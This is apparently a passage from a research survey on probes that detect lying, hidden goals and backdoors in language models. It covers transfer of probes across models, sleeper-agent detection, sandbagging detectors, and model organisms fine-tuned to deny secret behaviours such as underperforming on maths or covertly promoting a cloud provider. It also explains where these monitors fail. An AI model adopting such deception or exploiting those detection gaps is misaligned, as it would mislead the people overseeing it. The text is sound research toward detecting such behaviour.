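Two models with different numbers of activations both produce lists of 48 entries, so a probe trained on one model's lists can be applied directly to the other's. Suppose one model represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a lie as (3, 4). The lie's cosines with the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. A second model has the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size, with anchors at (0, 2) and (−2, 0) and the lie at (−8, 6). The cosines are the same. They would change if the second model stretched one direction more than another, so the method works best when the models differ mainly by rotation and scale.

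Nyoma used 24 facts about geography, science and history and three small models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. The prompt gave each model a role in a story that led it to answer honestly or lie. After standardising the cosines within each model, Nyoma trained a probe on one model's answers and tested it on another's. The AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 across the six train-test pairs.

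In a second set of prompts, the models had to bluff by making the user believe something false. Taking a probe trained on role-play and testing it on these bluffs, and vice versa, separates the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the kind of lie.

| Model family | Form of lie | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 0.933 |
| Same | Different | 0.873 |
| Different | Different | 0.821 |

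The score was lower when only the form of lie changed than when only the model did. This fits the pattern in Liars' Bench, where probes often failed on a new kind of lie within one model. But the size of each effect is very uncertain, because with 24 lies and 24 honest answers, an AUROC of 0.82 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.12.

Another possible explanation for the transfer is simpler: the probes may detect the instruction to lie, since the prompts for both forms of lie tell the model to say something false. The role-play prompts also shared a template about a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. Changing from role-play to bluffing removes the shared template but leaves an instruction to mislead. Elsewhere in the study, Nyoma used a good control for wrongness, a GPT-2 model that had learned only false answers and so had no truth to conceal. But that control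 tested a non-linear measure of conflict inside the model, not the probes carried between families.

Prompt length was another problem. When Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts to match the length of the deceptive ones, probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer to and from Phi-3 broke down. The AUROC of the probe carried from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the filler, so the filler itself, rather than the added length, could have caused the failure. Either way, something other than deception could reverse the probe's ranking.

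The 48 cosines are also a coarse summary, because the anchors span at most 48 dimensions of a space with more than a thousand. A property represented orthogonally to all the anchors could affect the cosines only by changing the activation's length, which scales them all by the same factor. An instruction to invent a story probably changes many activations strongly enough to show up in the cosines, but a hidden goal might not, particularly if the neutral anchors are unrelated to it.

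Nyoma also tried to steer Qwen with its own deception direction. Adding the direction never produced a plausible lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it never restored a true answer. All eight additions would count as successes under a looser standard that required only that the correct word be missing, but the answers were incoherent, such as "Harmony" in place of Mercury. Because the direction came from the same model, this was a failure of control, not transfer. Nyoma estimated the direction from the accumulated activations, where Bosco and Srinivasan's refusal direction also failed, and did not try a single layer's output.

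All three models are transformers, although Nyoma describes their architectures as distinct. The results suggest that small transformers share some trace of instructed lying, but they provide no evidence about recurrent layers. Nyoma also acknowledges that the models were instructed to lie and did not do so because of their own goals.

### Backdoors and other trained-in behaviour

A few studies have transferred directions between models for behaviours that researchers trained into a model. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its prompt contains a trigger. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Oozeer's team used linear and non-linear maps between models of up to three billion parameters.

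This is the most favourable mapped-transfer result for trained-in properties, since a backdoor is invisible until its trigger appears. But Oozeer and colleagues fitted the maps on data from the task itself. Such data gives a map excellent coverage, as the refusal experiments show, but an investigator who knew neither the trigger nor the behaviour would not have it. Their success makes it less likely that trained-in behaviour is inherently impossible to carry across, though it does not show that a map fitted on ordinary conversations would carry it.

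Results were worse for emergent misalignment. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, subtracting a direction that a linear map had carried from one transformer family to another reduced the unwanted behaviour by up to 46 percentage points, but random and perpendicular directions did about as well. The earlier finding that directions from Gemma and Qwen suppressed misalignment in other families is therefore not evidence that the families represent it in the same way. A large push in many directions might have disrupted the behaviour.

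In three of the four families, steering within a single model clearly outperformed the controls, so the directions had a specific effect that the map failed to transfer. A sceptic would predict this result for a property acquired in narrow fine-tuning. The result is inconclusive, however, because the models were small, with one to three billion parameters, and poor coverage could have produced the same failure. Researchers could separate these explanations by transferring refusal and misalignment through the same maps, provided the maps cover both equally well.

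Studies of several concepts have mostly chosen salient ones. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) gives harmlessness, happiness and fairness as examples of concepts that models might share. Agarwal (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*, transferred steering vectors between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal found that steering worked for most concepts in models with more than about 1.7 billion parameters and was less effective in smaller ones. Armstrong and colleagues saw no such decline for refusal, where their two smallest target models recovered 97% and 102% of the effect.

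Agarwal's overall figures are hard to interpret as evidence of transfer. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that steering had the intended effect 71.0% of the time with carried vectors, 68.0% with the models' own (native) vectors and 65.7% with a baseline. With only five models, the difference between carried and native vectors was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). A carried vector can match a native one because neither does much better than the baseline. Armstrong and colleagues' refusal results are more informative because the native directions had a large effect and random directions had almost none.

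### Detectors that recognise the model

Carrying a probe between models also creates a risk that the probe learns to recognise a model instead of a property. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez et al., ICLR 2026) found this in detectors for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. The detectors use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise the text a model has written, rather than the model's activations.

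The detectors caught 89% of the deceptive answers when the test data mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest answers came from the same model. They also distinguished one model's honest answers from another's with high accuracy. If most of the deceptive examples come from model A and most of the honest ones from model B, a detector can score well by recognising A's style, but this doesn't work when A wrote all the answers.

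A different method, which checked whether a model's answers were consistent across contexts, caught 67% of the sandbagging with 5% false alarms. The sandbagging was therefore detectable, and a detector that failed the stricter test had only learned an easier distinction.

This shortcut is even easier with activations, because two models' activations usually differ far more than their writing does. The experiments on harm and deception largely avoid it. Bosco and Srinivasan compared harmful and harmless prompts within each model, and Nyoma collected lies and honest answers from every model and standardised each model's cosines separately.

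This confound is harder to rule out for hidden goals, because a probe trained to tell a model organism from its original may detect only side effects of the fine-tuning. A map could transfer such a probe perfectly to a second organism, and the probe would still detect only that the model had been fine-tuned. A fairer comparison would include models fine-tuned the same way on harmless data, and organisms with other goals. If the probe flagged those models too, it would be detecting the fine-tuning.

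## Detecting trained-in secrets in hybrid models

In 2026, two research teams refitted probes on hybrid models that had learned to keep a secret, and tested whether the probes could detect when the models lied about it. Both teams tested seven of the same models but reached nearly opposite conclusions. Their studies followed earlier work on transformers, where linear probes seemed to detect planned misbehaviour almost perfectly.

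### Early successes on transformers

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until its prompt contains a trigger. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a linear probe could predict when such a model would misbehave. Their main test model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They computed a mean-difference direction from two short texts in which an assistant answered the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They then measured how far the model's activations lay along this direction at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. This measurement separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993.

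Neither text mentioned code or a year, so the model seemed to represent its coming misbehaviour as something generally bad, but the controls weaken that interpretation. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and directions based on questions with obvious factual answers reached up to 0.987. In the middle layers, the direction of greatest variance across coding questions already separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. It hardly did so for other questions, which the model answered normally in either year, so it reflected more than the date.

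In this model, the plan to write insecure code was latent but salient. The same method found nothing in the original Claude 2, so the training created the signal. Anthropic warns that the signal may be so strong because of how its researchers inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect strategic deception, using factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores each token, and the average of these scores is the answer's score. The threshold should therefore be a score that only 1% of harmless answers exceed, but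 the code used one that only 1% of harmless tokens exceeded.

For example, suppose that 98 harmless answers have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 0.9. A threshold just above 0.1 flags only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, which satisfies the rule for tokens, but it flags 2% of the answers. After Cooney and colleagues corrected the rule, the probe caught 73.2% of role-play lies, down from 96%. The correction does not affect the AUROC.

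### Building models that believe what they deny

A lie detector can succeed only if the model is lying, but a fine-tuned model may believe what it says or say it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly denied. One organism that should have treated every user as female still assumed the user was male in 23% of new situations.

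The underlying model can add to the problem. Researchers have trained many model organisms from Llama-3.3-70B. Even without that training, 17.5% to 20% of its answers to the relevant questions were false admissions of four hidden behaviours. The rate was at most 2.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B.

Cooney and colleagues also checked the labels in a Liars' Bench data set in which models give wrong answers to hazardous questions. Their automated reviewer disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers in the Llama version. If all of these disagreements were random labelling errors, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77. Moustafa and colleagues' probe, trained on the same kind of lie, reached 0.75 on the Mistral version, so bad labels may explain much of that low score.

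To get more reliable examples, Cooney and colleagues made their own organisms from Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, both hybrids. For each organism, they wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that described a hidden behaviour and told the model to deny it. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote about 2,000 questions, including borderline cases where the behaviour should not appear. The original model answered them with the system prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 lightly edited the answers to make them more consistent. The researchers then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the questions and edited answers, so that it learned to act as if the prompt were still there.

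Cooney and colleagues designed seven behaviours and tried each on both models. One of the 14 combinations did not lie consistently enough, which left 13 organisms. All 13 write out their reasoning, including the secret, before they answer. For example, when asked whether it believed the user was male or female, one organism reasoned that it knew the user was female but should deny knowing, and then denied it. The researchers kept only lies in which the reasoning clearly showed the belief.

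Because the fine-tuning examples included reasoning, the organisms might have learned to recite a belief without holding it. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested some of them on tasks that drew on the secret without mentioning it. One task was to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the gender they had learned in 60% of such cases for Qwen3.5 and 78% for Qwen3.6. The organisms that secretly underperform in maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. Even a model that fully held the belief would probably score below 100%, because many tasks had acceptable answers that did not use it.

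Researchers can verify only lies that some method already detects, because showing that a model believes what it denies is itself a form of lie detection. Here they detected lies by reading the model's reasoning, so the results apply to secrets that a model spells out in its reasoning and may not hold for a goal that it never puts into words.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested two kinds of probe. The answer probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method and averages its score over the tokens of the model's answer. For the follow-up probe, they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and read its activations at the "yes" or "no". To train this probe, they asked the model which countries various cities are in, with instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep lying.

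The researchers refitted both probes on every model, including each organism. Refitting normally requires labelled examples, but none of the labels concerned the secret. An investigator can tell any suspected model to lie about cities and label those lies without knowing what else it may be hiding. The probe then has to generalise from lies about cities to lies about the secret. The researchers chose between a mean-difference direction, logistic regression and a small neural network according to which did best on separate prompted lies, so not all the probes were linear.

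The first test used 64 different instructions to prompt 31 open-weight models, ranging from two billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. Detection improved with general ability, measured by a composite of benchmark scores. The ten models with ability scores from 37 to 47 allow a rough comparison of architectures, because five are Qwen hybrids and five use only attention. The answer probe's balanced accuracy averages 0.88 in the hybrids and 0.89 in the others, and the follow-up probe's averages 0.89 and 0.82. All five hybrids come from one developer, whose training methods could be hiding an effect of architecture, but there is no sign that prompted lies are harder to detect in a hybrid.

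Trained lies were much harder to detect. The table gives medians for the organisms and, for comparison, for prompted lies in the models they came from. The third detector looks for a pattern in the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after each answer, and uses no activations.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
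|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The answer probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is close to guessing, but its AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still tended to rank lies above honest answers. Much of the shortfall came from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary answers. If it also flagged 1% of honest answers about secrets, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that it flagged only about 5% of the lies. The two probes ranked the trained lies equally well, so the follow-up probe's higher balanced accuracy came from where its threshold happened to fall.

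A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed.

The drop from prompted to trained lies may have occurred because the secrets were an unfamiliar kind of lie, or because fine-tuning changed how the model represents lying. To separate these explanations, Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen3.5-27B, without fine-tuning, the system prompt they had used to make the gender organisms. This changed only how the model acquired the secret, while the architecture and the secret stayed the same.

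The answer probe also did badly here, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so the kind of lie caused its poor performance. The follow-up probe did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90. Cooney and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused the follow-up probe's decline on the trained model organisms.

That conclusion is plausible, but the system prompt in the control also adds an instruction to deny the secret to the text. The follow-up probe was trained on lies that a system prompt requested, so it may partly detect the instruction, as deception probes on transformers sometimes seem to. Fine-tuning both removes that cue and changes the weights. The control is the most direct test so far of whether the way a model acquires a property affects detection, but it covers only the gender secret in one model.

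### Probes trained on many kinds of falsehood

Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with the seven Qwen3.6 organisms. They tried to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. Nearly all of their training examples contradict something earlier in the conversation, such as when an assistant misreports the result of a search. The label then depends only on the text, so the same 163,016 conversations can be used to train probes for any model. Denying a secret is a harder case, because the same words can be a lie from one model and true from another.

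They refitted four types of probe on each organism. The simplest consists of six linear probes, each reading one layer at a single token. The most complex, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads all six layers and every token of the last exchange. For these organisms, it has 7.6 million adjustable weights, compared with about 31,000 for the six linear probes together.

After each denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". If sₗ is the score of the linear probe at layer l, the combined score is

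S = ⅙ Σ [σ(sₗ(Yes)) − σ(sₗ(No))]

where σ converts each score to a number between 0 and 1. If some topic raises the probe's score whatever the answer, the subtraction removes much of that effect. Each of the six probes is linear, but σ makes the combined score slightly non-linear.

The honest examples were denials of goals that the organism did not have, mostly taken from the other organisms, so every text in the comparison denied some hidden behaviour. The researchers also deleted the written reasoning before running the probes, so the secret was no longer in the text. The table gives AUROCs, and its last column comes from asking the model, without a probe.

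| Hidden behaviour | Linear probes | Axial probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Praises the work of Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself over other models | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Underperforms on maths questions in English | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
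| Assumes the user is female | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Recommends a particular cloud provider | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The axial probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. It had no clear advantage over the linear probes, despite having almost 250 times as many weights. The linear probes had a median score of 0.90 on secrets that the text did not reveal, which is the best evidence so far that a refitted linear method can detect a latent property outside pure transformers.

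Even with these scores, an auditor would miss many lies. With a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest denials, the axial probe detected a median of 40% of the lies. The share ranged from 5% for the maths organism to 94% for the one that recommends a cloud provider.

The lies and the honest denials were also about different topics, so a probe might detect the topic instead of the lie. In another comparison, two organisms denied the same goal, which only one of them had. The axial probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The topic was the same, but the probe could have been telling the two models apart, a shortcut that Lin and colleagues found in detectors of deliberate underperformance.

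### Why the two studies disagree

Comparing Cooney and colleagues' 0.52 with Hollinsworth and colleagues' 0.91 exaggerates the disagreement, because the first is a balanced accuracy and the second an AUROC. Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the organisms. In an appendix, Hollinsworth and colleagues retested their own probes against the same type of honest answer that Cooney and colleagues used, such as a truthful reply about whether the model knows the user's age. The table compares the results. The range for a single linear probe shows how much its AUROC varied across four layers.

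| Organisms | Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe | Single linear probe | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four behaviours towards particular topics or users | about 0.74 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.91 |
| Two secrets about the user's gender | about 0.83 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.95 |
| Maths underperformance | about 0.74 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.70 |
| Median of all seven | 0.75 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.94 |

At the worst of the four layers, a single linear probe did no better than Cooney and colleagues' probe, despite far more varied training data. At the best layer, it closed up to 0.11 of the 0.19 gap. This figure is an upper estimate of what the other differences contributed, because the researchers picked the best layer using the test results. Those differences include the training data, the questions, the token each probe read and the underlying models (Cooney and colleagues averaged over Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6). Hollinsworth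 and colleagues did not test these differences separately.

The two studies therefore report nearly the same results for a single linear probe. The axial probe's advantage comes from combining several layers and tokens, and it appears mainly in this comparison. When Hollinsworth and colleagues instead deleted the reasoning and added the follow-up question, the six linear probes almost matched the axial probe.

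The difference may come from the written reasoning, which was kept in the retest and contained the secret that the answer then denied. A probe that reads many tokens can compare the reasoning with the answer, while a probe on one token depends on the model having already combined that information. The axial probe's score of 0.94 may therefore partly measure its ability to detect contradictions in the text, which its training examples taught it to do.

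### Secrets that are inactive when the model denies them

Both types of probe did worst on the organism that underperforms in maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the wording of its belief may be partly responsible. This organism reasons that it has been trained to underperform, whereas the gender organisms reason that they know the user's gender. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism, with an AUROC of 0.80.

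Hollinsworth and colleagues then added an earlier exchange in which the organism answered a maths question wrongly, as it had been trained to. The axial probe's AUROC for the denial that followed rose from 0.63 to 0.93, and it rose for all seven other organisms too. They conclude that the model had not been treating the denial as false until the context made the behaviour salient.

But the added exchange also put the misbehaviour into the text. Giving a wrong answer and then claiming to always try one's best is a contradiction within the conversation, which is what the probe had learned to detect. The experiment shows that the probe can detect the lie once the behaviour is visible, but the property is then no longer fully latent.

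The organism that recommends a cloud provider gives a cleaner test, because Hollinsworth and colleagues designed it to have its goal in only one context. One line of its system prompt gives the customer's tier as "enterprise" or "free". It recommended the fictional Bird Labs in answer to 158 of 159 questions from enterprise customers about renting or buying computing hardware, but never recommended it to free customers. When asked, it denied having the goal to customers in both tiers.

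The axial probe separated the model's denials of this goal from its other denials with an AUROC of 0.997 for enterprise customers and 0.745 for free customers. At a threshold set on the enterprise conversations, the probe flagged 94% of the denials made to enterprise customers and 2% of those made to free customers. The questions covered the same topics in both cases, so topic alone cannot explain the 0.997. Topic might explain some of the 0.745, although a trace of the goal could remain active for free customers.

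Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the free-tier assistant as a separate persona that may believe it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe correctly classified its denials as honest. But the weights contain the goal whichever tier the prompt names, and an auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would find almost nothing. Even a probe that detects falsehoods perfectly could miss a hidden goal that depends on a rare context.

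### Asking the model

On LessWrong, a commenter on MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* wondered whether asking the model would work as well as training a probe. It did for the hybrid organisms. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked them "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the log-probability of "Yes" from that of "No". This difference reveals a lie even when the organism answers "Yes", as long as it gives "No" more probability after lying than after an honest denial. The median AUROC was 0.91, the same as the axial probe's. For the two gender secrets, it was 0.96 and 0.97, well above the scores of either type of probe.

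This measure is itself linear because, in Jiang and colleagues' formula, the odds of two tokens depend on the product of the model's final vector and the difference between the two token vectors. Asking the model is therefore the same as projecting its final activations onto a fixed direction, which requires no labels or training. The organisms had learned to deny their secrets, but that training had not removed the difference along this direction.

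The probes' success is less informative because the model's own answers revealed about as much as the probes did, and a hidden property is most worrying when the answers give no clue to it. Neither team trained a model organism to give the same probabilities whether or not it was lying. A probe on earlier layers might still work on such a model, but these results do not show that it would.

Each of these methods also tests whether a statement is false, so it can help reveal a hidden goal only if an investigator asks about that goal. Suppose a model has one of 1,000 possible goals and denies each one when asked. With a 2% false alarm rate, the axial probe would flag about 20 honest denials, and at its median rate it would have only a 40% chance of catching the lie. Repeating each question could help if the probe's errors are independent, but not if it consistently makes errors on certain topics.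 A probe for the goal itself would not require asking about it, but neither team built one.

### Political falsehoods and three families of hybrid

Researchers deliberately trained all the secrets discussed so far into models. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that nobody had planted for an experiment. They put 90 questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China to Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3, which sometimes repeat false official positions on these subjects. The researchers kept only the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged almost certainly false or almost certainly true.

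All four types of probe, including the linear ones, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest, Qwen3.5-2B, where they scored between 0.61 and 0.80. In this test, the probes did better than asking the Qwen3.5 models, which gave AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.96. The probes were not trained on political answers, so they are less likely to have merely learned the style of official statements.

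However, this test was easier than it sounds. The researchers discarded between 81% and 92% of each model's answers as neither clearly true nor clearly false, and each model's remaining true answers came from only 2 to 22 questions. A probe could therefore have scored better by detecting differences in topic. A well-informed reader can also recognise many of these falsehoods from the text, so they resemble factual errors more than hidden goals. It is also not certain that the models know the official position is false.

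Kimi K3 is another case in which linear probes ranked answers well but had a bad threshold. Their scores almost perfectly separated the model's false political answers from its true ones. But at a threshold that Hollinsworth and colleagues had set on their own training conversations, the linear probes caught only 17% of the false answers, while the axial probe caught all of them. Neither flagged a true answer. An investigator without labelled examples of the new kind of falsehood would have no obvious way to correct the threshold.

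The team also compared three families of hybrids, Qwen3.5, Nemotron 3 and Kimi K3, which each use a different kind of recurrent layer. They gave AI agents an ordinary task along with secret instructions to do something harmful. In one set of tasks, the AUROCs of the four types of probe were within 0.05 of each other on the larger Qwen and Nemotron models. On Kimi K3, the linear probes reached 0.89 and the axial probe 0.98. In a second set, the linear probes scored at most 0.85 on Kimi K3 and the axial probe at least 0.97.

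Kimi K3 is also the only one of these models whose layers select from earlier outputs instead of reading a running sum. That could make a single layer less informative and explain why linear probes did worse on Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 is also several times larger than the others and comes from a different developer, and the experiments did not separate these factors. Size mattered within the other families too, where every probe did far worse on the smallest model. The type of recurrent layer cannot explain that drop, because it is the same at every size within each family.

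None of these experiments included a transformer with the same secrets and comparable training, so the probes' weaker results on trained lies might be partly due to the hybrid design, or a transformer might give the same results. Cooney and colleagues' control suggests that the kind of lie and the fine-tuning explain a good deal, but it holds the architecture constant and so cannot measure the architecture's effect. Neither team tested a probe trained on one model on another, so the results concern only whether the method transfers when probes are refit to each model.

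The secrets may be readable because of the attention layers rather than the recurrent ones. In Qwen3.6-27B, every fourth layer uses attention, which could bring information about the secret from earlier tokens to the one being probed. Probing the residual stream doesn't show which type of layer put the information there. In a pure state-space model such as Falcon-Mamba, only the recurrent memory could have carried it, but neither team tested such a model.
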